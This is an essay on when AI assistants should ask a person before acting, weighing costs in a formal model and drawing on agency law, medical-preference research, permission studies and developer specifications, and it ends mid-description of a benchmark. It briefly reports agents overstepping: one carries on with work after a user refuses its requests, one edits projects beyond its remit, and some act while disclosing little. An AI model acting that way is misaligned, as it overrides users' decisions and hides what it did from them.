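If a single question would settle the matter, the calculation is simple. Let $p$ now be the chance that the assistant picks what the person would have picked, and $L$ the loss from a wrong pick. The expected loss from acting without asking is $(1-p)L$, and the assistant should ask when this is greater than $c$.

This still leaves out whether the person wants to choose. Let $q$ be the chance that they do, and $v$ what they lose if the assistant takes the choice away. Then

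$$\text{cost of acting} = (1-p)L + qv, \qquad \text{cost of asking} = c$$

The term $qv$ is an addition for illustration and comes from neither paper. (In the earlier formula for when people keep a decision, $c$ stood for the value of control, a role that $v$ plays here.) Measure everything in euros, and suppose the person would pay 2 euros to avoid a question:

| Decision | $p$ | $L$ | $q$ | $v$ | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better option |
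|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch order | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 2 | Act |
| Non-refundable flight | 0.95 | 400 | 0.1 | 1 | 20.0 + 0.1 = 20.1 | 2 | Ask |
| Wedding gift | 0.95 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.5 + 16.0 = 16.5 | 2 | Ask |

The assistant is more likely to get the flight right than the lunch, but it should ask before booking the flight because a mistake would cost 40 times as much. A mistake with the gift would cost the same as one with the lunch, but almost all of the harm in choosing the gift without asking comes from taking the choice away from someone who probably wanted to make it.

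Suppose the assistant predicts the person so well that $p$ is 1 in all three cases. The loss from acting falls to 0.1 for both the lunch and the flight, so neither needs a question. The assistant should still ask about the gift, where the loss falls only from 16.5 to 16, because predicting someone's taste better doesn't settle who should choose.

Models without such a term lead to a different conclusion. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act, propose the action and wait for a person's verdict, or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the person blocks the action exactly when it is bad, the average rises to 8. But if the robot is certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by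 waiting, even if the person always chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative machine's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about what people want and the assumption that they choose effectively. By that reasoning, an assistant that was certain of the right gift would have no reason to let the guest choose it.

A designer could address this within Horvitz's scheme by assigning a lower utility to acting when the person likes to choose. But the designer would have to think of doing so, and the assistant would need evidence about $q$ as well as $p$.

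The distinction also affects what to ask. Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no value as information if the answer can't change what the assistant believes, what it may do or which action is best. "Shall I buy the cookbook?" has almost no such value when the assistant is already 95% sure that the guest would pick the cookbook. "Would you like to choose the gift yourself?" is more useful, because the assistant doesn't know the answer and would act on it.

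### What a question costs

The examples fix $c$ at 2, but the same question can cost much more at one moment than at another. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), estimated the cost by asking people how much they would pay to avoid various interruptions while in various states, such as concentrating alone, talking in the office or driving. The system then estimated the person's current state from their calendar, their activity on the computer and, where available, a microphone and camera. The expected cost is the average over the possible states:

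$$c = \sum_j P(\text{state } j) \times (\text{cost of interrupting in state } j)$$

If there is a 70% chance that the traveller is concentrating and would pay 3 euros to be left alone, and a 30% chance that they are free and would pay 50 cents, then $c$ is 2.25 euros.

Much of the time lost to a question comes after the person has answered it, as they return to their task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 office workers for two weeks and counted about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. They cite earlier experiments in which people took longer to resume a task, and felt worse, if they were interrupted when their mental workload was high. According to *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, people often take many minutes to get back to what they were doing after an alert. *Agentic Coding Needs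 Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10 to 15 minutes when fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. At a wage of 30 euros an hour, even ten lost minutes cost 5 euros, more than twice the figure in the examples. Someone who is waiting for a bus may lose almost no time to a question.

This makes timing important. A speaker in the middle of a presentation might pay 30 euros not to hear from an assistant. An assistant following the simple sum would then buy both the flight and the gift without asking, which is absurd if the presentation ends in 20 minutes and the fare will still be available. The sum needs to include a third option, waiting, and the cost of the delay. LookOut had a basic version of this. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so the program waited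 longer to offer help with longer messages.

An assistant may also be able to find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records, ask a person or work on other parts of the task. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the agent should eventually stop searching and ask. In one of their examples, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. An agent can be better off asking sooner if it has other useful work to do while it waits for a reply. These results assume that the records and the person both give correct answers. Searching mainly improves the estimate of $p$, not of $q$.

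### Between acting and asking

An assistant can recommend one option and ask for a yes or no, rather than buying without asking or posing an open question. For example, "The 10:40 is cheapest and lands at two. Shall I book it?" takes less effort to answer than "Which flight would you like?" If this halves the burden of asking to 1, it is clearly the best way to handle the flight.

Proposing an option for approval works less well for the gift. The guest can reject the cookbook, but if they wanted to think of the gift themselves, a veto gives them only part of what they wanted. Suppose such a guest still loses half of $v$ when they approve someone else's idea. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, plus 1 for the question, for a total of 9. An open question has a loss of 2 and leaves the whole choice with the guest. Tang and colleagues similarly note that suggestions in general preserve the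 user's control but can also steer the choice and encourage people to rely on the system too much.

#### Acting reversibly and reporting

If the person can easily undo an action, the assistant can take it and tell them afterwards. Reversibility lowers $L$, because a wrong pick then causes only the trouble of undoing it. For example, the federal rule in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* requires US airlines to either hold a fare without payment or allow cancellation without penalty for at least 24 hours, if the customer books a week or more before departure.

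Suppose the assistant books the flight, cancelling it would cost 5 euros' worth of bother, and there is a 95% chance that the traveller would notice a wrong booking in time. The cost of acting becomes

$$0.05 \times (0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 400) + 0.1 \approx 1.3$$

which is less than the 2 euros for a question. If the chance of noticing is only 90%, the cost is 2.3 and the assistant should ask after all. The right to cancel is therefore worth little without a report that the traveller reads, and reading it takes attention too. If that costs more than about 0.7, asking is again the better option even in the first case.

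Agents may not be good at reporting. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents, this time with an action that could be undone. The agents acted more often but disclosed little.

It is also easy to overestimate what someone can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action: there is a complete record of how things were before, whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A private draft can meet all three, but a message to the bride fails the third as soon as she reads it, even if the assistant deletes it a minute later.

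When the assistant can't fully undo an action, it may still be able to compensate, for example by sending a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise treats clearing a draft text field as reversible, a cancellation sent after a mistaken notification as only counterbalancing it, and a completed payment as irreversible. A refund may return a hotel guest's money but not recover the last available room.

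Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since. Their draft ratings sort 536 agent tools into five classes. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 were in the least reversible one. When one of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the ratings with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and placed 67 in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, and an assistant would have to guess at these things too.

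Horvitz also suggests limiting the damage by doing less when uncertain. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar to the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a travel assistant that isn't sure which flight the user wants could hold the fare without buying the ticket.

#### Grouping questions

Wang and colleagues separate the cost of notifying someone from the cost of answering. This shows why combining questions can help, although their model doesn't combine them. Suppose the 2 euros consist of 1.5 for the interruption and 0.5 for the answer. Asking three questions separately would cost 6 euros, while asking them in one message would cost 3.

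Grouping questions also changes which ones are worth asking. The lunch order didn't justify a question of its own, because the penalty was 1.1 for acting and 2 for asking. But if the assistant is already interrupting to ask about the flight, asking about lunch too adds only 0.5, so it should ask.

The saving from collecting questions has to be weighed against the delay. If an assistant waits until the evening to ask, the fare may be gone. Questions from several agents can also delay each other. In Wang and colleagues' model, the person answers one question at a time, and which should come first depends on all the others, so an agent that looks only at its own task can't work out the order. In one example, two tasks are waiting and the person should deal with the urgent one first. When the researchers add a third task that only the person can resolve, it becomes better to answer the less urgent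 of the original two first, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its answer in the records.

### Where the sum can mislead

The numbers are hard to estimate, but even large errors would not change some decisions about whether to ask. With the other figures unchanged, the assistant should ask about the flight unless it is more than 99.5% sure of its pick, and about the gift unless the chance that the guest wants to choose is below 7.5%. A smaller error could change the decision about lunch, since the assistant should ask if its chance of getting lunch right is 80% instead of 90%.

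Overconfidence is more dangerous when $L$ is large. An assistant that is 99.8% sure of the flight will estimate the cost of acting at 0.9 and book it. If it is right only 95% of the time, the true cost is 20.1. Dong and colleagues found that the models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave reasonably accurate probabilities when guessing animals but less accurate ones when diagnosing diseases, where mistakes matter more. Too much doubt is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but will be too inefficient to be useful.

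Even rough estimates of whether a question is worth asking can beat simpler rules. Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model was confident enough, and never asking. The tasks included choosing a flight for someone after seeing five of their earlier choices. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned only the alternatives to each task. It did badly when the penalty for asking was high. In a guessing game with the highest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

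The value of choosing, $v$, may be the hardest number to estimate. The control premium is evidence that it is often above zero, but we can't use an average from quiz bets to estimate how much someone values choosing a friend's wedding gift. Horvitz let LookOut's users avoid this calculation by setting the two thresholds themselves. A person who can't say what $v$ is may still be able to give a rule, such as "always ask me about presents."

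The simple sum also assumes that every question costs the same, however many came before it. Dong and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it is a simplification. If each question in a day costs 1 euro more than the last, and the first costs 2 euros, the tenth costs 11. An assistant that judges each question separately could use up the person's patience on small matters in the morning, so that by the afternoon a question worth 10 euros is no longer worth asking. People may also pay less attention to each request, which is called approval fatigue. The assistant should therefore count a question's effect on later ones as part of its cost.

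Asking helps only if the person considers the answer. In the robot example, waiting for a careful person raised the average value from 4 to 8. If the person approves every good action but also lets through 90% of the bad ones, the average is only 4.4, and a gain of 0.4 would rarely justify the interruption. In an extreme case given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But when the stakes are high, even careless answers can make a question worthwhile. At a cost of 2 euros, the flight question is worth asking if the traveller would catch just one in ten wrong bookings.

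A more basic problem with treating a person's wish to decide as one cost among others is that other costs can outweigh it. If the cost of interrupting the guest is above 16.5, the calculation favours buying the gift without asking, even with an 80% chance that the guest wanted to choose it. That may be tolerable when the assistant is guessing at an unstated wish, but not when the guest has said "don't buy anything without asking me." Tang and colleagues argue that permission must be a hard limit that no expected benefit can override. Their agent first rules out actions it has no verified permission to take and actions with too high a risk of severe loss, then compares the rest. It may still ask for permission, but it can't infer permission from the person's acceptance of similar actions before.

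The sum leaves out harm to other people. Horvitz compares the value of acting and not acting "for the user", and $L$ and $v$ are also losses to the person who gave the instruction. Suppose an assistant reserves tables at four restaurants so that the user can decide on the night. This costs the user nothing if cancellation is free, but three restaurants may turn other diners away for tables that stay empty. A designer could add this harm to the losses from acting, but asking wouldn't remove it as it does the other two losses, because the user may well approve all four bookings.

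## What tells an assistant how much say a person wants?

To decide whether a question is worth asking, an assistant needs a rough estimate of $q$, the chance that the person wants to make the choice. Doctors have to estimate something similar whenever a patient has more than one reasonable treatment, and they aren't very good at it.

### How well do doctors guess?

Researchers often measure what patients want with the Control Preferences Scale, a set of five cards that Degner and colleagues designed. Each card describes a role in a sentence and a cartoon, and patients sort the cards from the role they would like most to the one they would like least. In *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making*, the roles are:

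- A: the patient decides alone.
- B: the patient decides after considering the doctor's opinion.
- C: the patient and the doctor decide together.
- D: the doctor decides after seriously considering the patient's opinion.
- E: the doctor decides.

The middle cards separate having a voice in a decision from having the final say, and many people want only a voice. In a survey of 2,765 US adults, run alongside the 2002 General Social Survey, 96% preferred doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. An approval prompt gives people the final say without first offering them choices or asking their opinion.

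The share of patients who want a passive role in medical decisions varies widely between studies. It was 8% among 71 kidney transplant patients in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, and 52% among 73 people aged 70 or over with advanced bowel cancer in *Desire for information and involvement in treatment decisions* (Elkin, Kim and colleagues, 2007). *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients more often want a passive role when researchers ask about medical decisions in general than when they ask about a specific treatment. Nearly all the patients in *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life* found it hard to choose a single role, because they could imagine wanting different ones for different decisions.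 Users would have the same difficulty if an assistant asked them on the first day how much they like to be consulted.

In *Patient preferences versus physician perceptions of treatment decisions in cancer care*, Bruera and colleagues (2001) asked 78 cancer patients which of five roles they preferred, and asked their doctors to predict the answers. The doctors predicted the exact role for 38% of patients. With the roles grouped into active, shared and passive, they were right for 45%, while random guesses in the same proportions would have been right for about 36%. Since 63% of the patients wanted to share the decision, always guessing "shared" would have been much more accurate than the doctors' predictions.

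The oncologists in Elkin and colleagues' study did about as badly, matching their patients' wishes about control in 41% of cases. Doctors also err in different directions. The doctors in Bruera and colleagues' study underestimated how many patients wanted to share the decision. In *A Survey Study of Patient-Physician Communication and Treatment Decision-Making Preference*, doctors treating a type of blood cancer often thought that patients whose disease was stable wanted to make the final decision themselves. Far more of those patients wanted to decide together with the doctor, and the next largest group wanted the doctor to decide after hearing their thoughts.

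Doctors may be following their own habits. *Clinical decision-making*, a national survey of US physicians, found that doctors' preferred role was by far the strongest predictor of the role they thought they played, and 87% believed they were practising in their preferred way. If they adapted to each patient, they would presumably depart from that preference more often. An assistant's equivalent is its default behaviour, which a developer chooses before knowing anything about the user.

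### What may an agent assume?

In law, when one person (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act for them, the agent has *express authority* to do what the principal has asked and *implied authority* to do what the task requires, even if the principal didn't mention it. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, extends the agent's authority to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them (quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, 2025). If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, the agent should follow that meaning. Otherwise the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person would in the circumstances.

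For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf. Someone hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that requires arbitration of any claim over the seller's bullying of the principal at school. Open Casebook bases a version of this example on a real case, in which the court held that a tax and estate planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form had no authority to do so.

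The same test applies if the wedding guest tells an assistant to book a flight to the wedding. The assistant may pay the fare, enter the passport number and accept the airline's conditions, because the guest can't fly otherwise. It may not open an airline credit card in the guest's name to get a discount, or tell the couple that the guest is coming, because the booking requires neither. If the couple call off the wedding before the assistant has booked the flight, it should stop, because under section 3.09 an agent's authority ends once the agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree.

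How much the assistant may spend is less clear. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) considers an agent who has no instructions about price and uses the most expensive courier. It concludes that the agent probably had implied authority to do so because the delivery was urgent. By that reasoning, the assistant could book an expensive seat for a guest who has to leave tonight, but probably not for one leaving in three months.

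*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares an agent's authority to a specification in computer science, but agency law has a rule for filling gaps in that authority. Principals need such a rule because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, controlling an agent closely loses them much of the benefit of delegating.

The legal test also distinguishes knowing what a person would like from knowing whether they want the assistant to act on it. Section 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires the agent to reasonably believe "that the principal wishes the agent so to act". An assistant that is certain the guest would like to give the couple a cookbook still has no authority to buy one unless it has reason to think the guest wants the assistant to do so.

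But an assistant can stay within its legal authority and still decide more than the person wanted. A guest who writes "sort out a present for Ana and Tom" has arguably authorised the assistant to choose one. If the guest had been looking forward to choosing it, they would be annoyed, and the law would not help them.

### Clues in what people say and do

The best evidence is what someone says about the decision at hand, such as "you pick" or "show me first". Even this can mislead, because people may say "whatever you think" to be polite, or because they are busy and would care if they stopped to consider it. It can also be unclear how much an answer covers. Someone who rejects a hotel may think it is too expensive, or may have decided to stay with a cousin. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. One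 interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. The paper recommends letting people specify whether a "no" rules out one action or a whole approach.

A detailed request can mean two things. Someone who asks for an aisle seat on a morning flight, under 300 euros and not through Frankfurt, clearly cares about the flight. They may want to approve everything else too, or they may have listed all that matters to them and be happy to leave the rest to the assistant. Short requests are no easier to interpret. "Get them a present" could come from a guest who doesn't mind what it is, one who hasn't thought about it yet, or one who assumes they will see some options first.

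Expertise is just as ambiguous. In the 2002 survey, more educated people were more likely to want an active part in medical decisions, and Steffel and Williams' participants delegated more when they found a choice hard. Both results suggest that people who know less want less say. But a former travel agent might choose a flight personally because they enjoy it, or leave it to the assistant because they can quickly spot a bad booking. Expertise is a better guide to which questions someone can answer than to how much say they want.

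Assistants can also learn from past approvals and corrections. Salerno and colleagues mention Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent consults them. But they warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Of the 107 practitioners who answered their questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the true figures could well be higher, since few people like to admit carelessness.

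A correction is better evidence because it takes some effort, but it mostly shows what the person thinks of the option. If the guest swaps the cookbook for a vase, the assistant learns about the guest's taste in presents. If the guest throws out the whole list and starts again, the assistant learns more about who should be choosing. A person who corrects nothing may be content with the choice or may not have noticed it.

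An assistant can also consider whether a choice concerns the person's goal or only how to reach it. Implied authority depends on this distinction. Users of Claude Code make most of the planning decisions but few of the execution ones. The distinction fails when people care about the means themselves. If someone has given up flying on principle, an assistant that books them a flight because it is faster has overruled them on something important.

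An assistant's ability to do something isn't evidence that the person wants it done. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Two thirds of the practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. A guest who connects their email so an assistant can find the invitation hasn't asked it to answer their other messages.

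A decision's effects on other people are a reason for caution, but they don't show whether someone wants to make it themselves. The people who imagined booking a hotel for their boss were more eager to delegate the choice, but someone booking for elderly parents might feel that a good son or daughter ought to choose the room personally. The parents may want a say too, and an assistant that has heard only from their child can't assume the child speaks for them.

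### Rules set in advance

Because these clues are so ambiguous, letting people write standing rules might work better. Many of the practitioners already had such limits: 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well rules work for people outside the software industry.

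In the experiment, 113 people supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

- *Approval one by one* (34 people): participants allowed or denied every action.
- *Review by a model* (44 people): an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven extras, to the participant.
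- *Standing rules* (35 people): before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

People with rules blocked the fewest extras, about 40%, compared with 60% with one-by-one approval and 54% with review by a model. After Yan adjusted for differences between the actions and their order, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points. The 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

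The rules blocked so little because most of them only required the assistant to ask for approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 extra actions triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

| Extra action | Approved: one by one | Approved: review by a model | Approved: standing rules |
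|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column includes only people who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Those most opposed to an assistant reading their messages had often chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt, which raises the approval rate. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people in the whole rules group (54%), still more than in the other groups. Perhaps people felt safer because they had set rules and so looked less closely at each prompt, but the experiment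 didn't test this.

One reason people chose "ask" was that the categories grouped together actions they wanted handled differently. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples of each kind of action. For spending, the examples were a small fee needed for something they had requested and an optional extra they hadn't requested. In the rules group, people gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. But of the 22 cases where someone had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, only 11 led to the matching rule. People also seem reluctant to commit in advance to a rule for cases they can't foresee.

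Whether the rules failed depends on what people wanted from them. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the request, but someone who approves a lounge pass may want one. They have also made the decision themselves, so the assistant hasn't overstepped. More worryingly, people in the rules group approved 24 of 56 extra actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. The study can't show whether they changed their minds once they saw the details or approved without thinking.

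The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but setting them took time, and the overall saving of about 13 seconds wasn't statistically reliable. The rules would presumably save more time over a longer day, since people set them only once. The experiment took about 11 minutes and involved no actual money or messages, so people may have approved things they would refuse in real life. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

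Yan suggests that an assistant could propose narrower rules as it goes along. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, for example, the assistant could offer to stop asking about messages to that person. The user has to confirm the rule, so they can say whether their approvals reflected a preference or only a habit.

### Training a model to know when to ask

Developers can also train a model to judge for itself when to ask. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did this with an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, on software problems and difficult research questions. Their method has five steps:

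1. A language model turns a precise request into a vague one. For the software problems, this cut the average length from 194 words to 11.
2. Another language model plays the user. It has the precise request, which the agent can't see, and one of 20 preferences about questions, such as wanting them only at the start, only as multiple choice or not at all.
3. The agent works on the task and can question the simulated user at any point.
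4. The simulated user rates the effort of answering each question. Effort is low if the answer is in the precise request, medium if the user thinks about it but can't answer, and high if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code.
5. The training program scores eight attempts at each task and makes the model more likely to behave as it did in the better ones.

The score is the sum of three rewards:

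$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}$$

The first depends on how well the agent did the task. The second adds 0.05 if all the questions were low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The third adds 0.05 if the agent fully respected the user's preference and subtracts points if it didn't, for example one point for asking questions when the user wanted none.

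Suppose two attempts each earn 0.6 for the task and respect the user's preference. One asks a low-effort question and scores 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.7, while the other asks a high-effort question and scores 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15. The penalties serve the same purpose as the amount the expected-utility rule subtracts for asking, but the model learns which questions are worth asking by trial and error rather than by explicit calculation.

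The table gives the results for finding the faulty part of a program from a vague request, with each score out of 100:

| Model | Task | Low effort for the user | Followed the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Training on the task alone improved the work just as much but made the model worse at following users' preferences. With all three rewards, the model also learned to tell vague requests from precise ones. Before training, it asked questions in half of the vague software tasks. Afterward, it asked in all of them, but still seldom asked when the request was precise.

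Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. Participants gave the trained model an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems. In 79% of sessions with the trained model, they thought the number of questions was about right. The trained model had asked simulated users hardly any high-effort questions, but it asked the participants more of them than the other models did. Some participants complained that its questions were generic or excessive, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

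These complaints may come partly from how the simulation works. Every vague request in it started as a precise one, so there is always a missing detail to ask for. Real people also leave things out because they don't care about them or haven't decided yet, so they may not have an answer ready when asked. An agent trained only on simulated users like these could learn to treat every gap as a forgotten requirement.

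The 20 preferences cover the number, timing and style of questions, not which decisions the user wants to make. One of the preferences reserved for testing is that every question contain a joke. A user who wants no questions hasn't necessarily delegated the decision. A wedding guest who hates being questioned might still want to pick the gift from a list. The training therefore teaches a model which questions are useful and easy to answer, but very little about $q$.

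Researchers could give simulated users wishes of this kind and penalise an agent for ignoring them. But a simulated user's wishes come only from its designers or its underlying model, so they can't show how many guests would rather choose the gift themselves. To find that out, researchers need to ask real people about particular decisions. At the end of Yan's experiment, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. An assistant could occasionally ask its user to review its decisions in the same way, with "I'd have liked to choose this myself" as an additional answer.

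## What are today's assistants told to do, and what do they do?

Besides using rewards to teach a model when to ask, some developers write down in ordinary language how they want it to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec defines how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Microsoft followed on 14 September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is 37 pages long according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

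Microsoft isn't yet training models on its draft code of conduct, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027 (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so someone using a Microsoft product may be talking to a model that the code doesn't apply to.

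### What the developers ask for

All three companies rank whose instructions a model should follow. Microsoft's draft code puts its own rules first, then the policies of the operator (whoever builds a product on the model), and then the user's preferences. OpenAI and Anthropic use broadly the same order. An airline could therefore tell its booking assistant to offer insurance with every ticket, even to passengers who don't want to be asked.

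Within those limits, Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then fix it the user's way. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a similar OpenAI guideline, "Highlight possible misalignments". Under it, a model that thinks a conversation is working against the user's longer-term goals should mention this briefly and then accept what the user decides. Both rules work well once the user has decided something, but they help less with the wedding gift, where the guest hasn't decided anything and the assistant doesn't know whether the guest wants to.

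OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". In a live chat, it should often give its best guess and state what it assumed. It should guess more readily when it is working alone and an answer would be slow to arrive, and confirm more before actions that could have serious consequences in the real world. This is roughly Horvitz's rule without the numbers. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when they are genuinely ambiguous.

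Neither company defines "appropriate" or "genuinely". If a guest asks for a hotel near the church, and the options are a cheap one 300 metres away and a lovely one a kilometre away, a reasonable assistant could book either or ask. OpenAI's reasons for asking mostly concern the consequences of guessing wrong rather than who should choose.

OpenAI's Model Spec makes its rule on clarifying questions a guideline, the lowest level of authority, so a user can override it even implicitly. That seems right for a rule about how often to interrupt someone, because a user who writes "I'm boarding, just sort it out" shouldn't also have to tell the assistant explicitly not to ask questions.

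Microsoft is the most specific about models acting alone. As Hennis describes its draft code, autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. The model should have only the access it needs and should alert people to lasting operations before running them. It must never resist interruption or shutdown, and it should fail a task rather than seriously violate the code. By default, web pages, files and other AI systems can't authorise anything, so a hotel's website couldn't approve an upgrade on the guest's behalf.

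Even here, "before running them" doesn't specify how long before. An assistant could tell the guest about a purchase a second before making it, which would give them notice but little chance to object.

OpenAI also wants a model working alone to stay within an agreed scope, which can cover what it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it should check back. Anthropic puts more weight on the time lost by waiting. On a long task, it wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as posting a question and continuing with something else, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. For example, an assistant planning a honeymoon could reserve refundable hotels, list them and carry on, but it should stop before paying for a nonrefundable safari.

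OpenAI and Anthropic both give their models instructions that apply when someone asks what they ought to choose. OpenAI tells its models not to lie or flatter and, by default, to give information on topics such as law and medicine without giving regulated advice. Anthropic wants Claude to be frank and to deal with the person's actual situation instead of hedging to protect itself. It gives "always recommend professional help" on emotional topics as an example of a rule that could teach Claude the wrong lesson if Claude had to follow it even when it didn't serve the person. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to protect people's ability to reason for themselves.

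These aims can conflict. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in Oslo, and Claude thinks they clearly should. A frank friend would say so, but someone more worried about the person's independent reasoning might only set out the considerations. Anthropic does rule out the compromise of giving a deliberately weak answer and presenting it as a full one. It asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

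Anthropic deliberately leaves so much to judgement. It grants that fixed rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour. But it objects that a model can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. That objection seems strong for decisions about flights and presents, because the same guest wants to choose one and not the other, and no developer could write a rule for every guest.

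Telling a model to ask "as appropriate" makes it hard to say when the model has done something wrong, because two people who have read the same document could reasonably disagree about whether it complied. An outsider can more easily check whether a model kept working past an agreed stopping point. Hennis advises companies to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of the developer's intentions, not as a control. Someone has to test models to find out what they actually do.

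### How often models ask and defer

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as people's capacity to shape their own future by acting. Two of the six are asking clarifying questions and deferring important decisions. For each behaviour, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes 3,000 messages from imaginary users. Each time, it sees three handwritten examples and a sentence of background (the user is choosing between two job offers, for instance) to keep the messages varied.
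2. GPT-4.1 rates the messages, and the researchers keep the best 2,000.
3. A program groups these into 500 clusters of similar messages and keeps the most central one from each.
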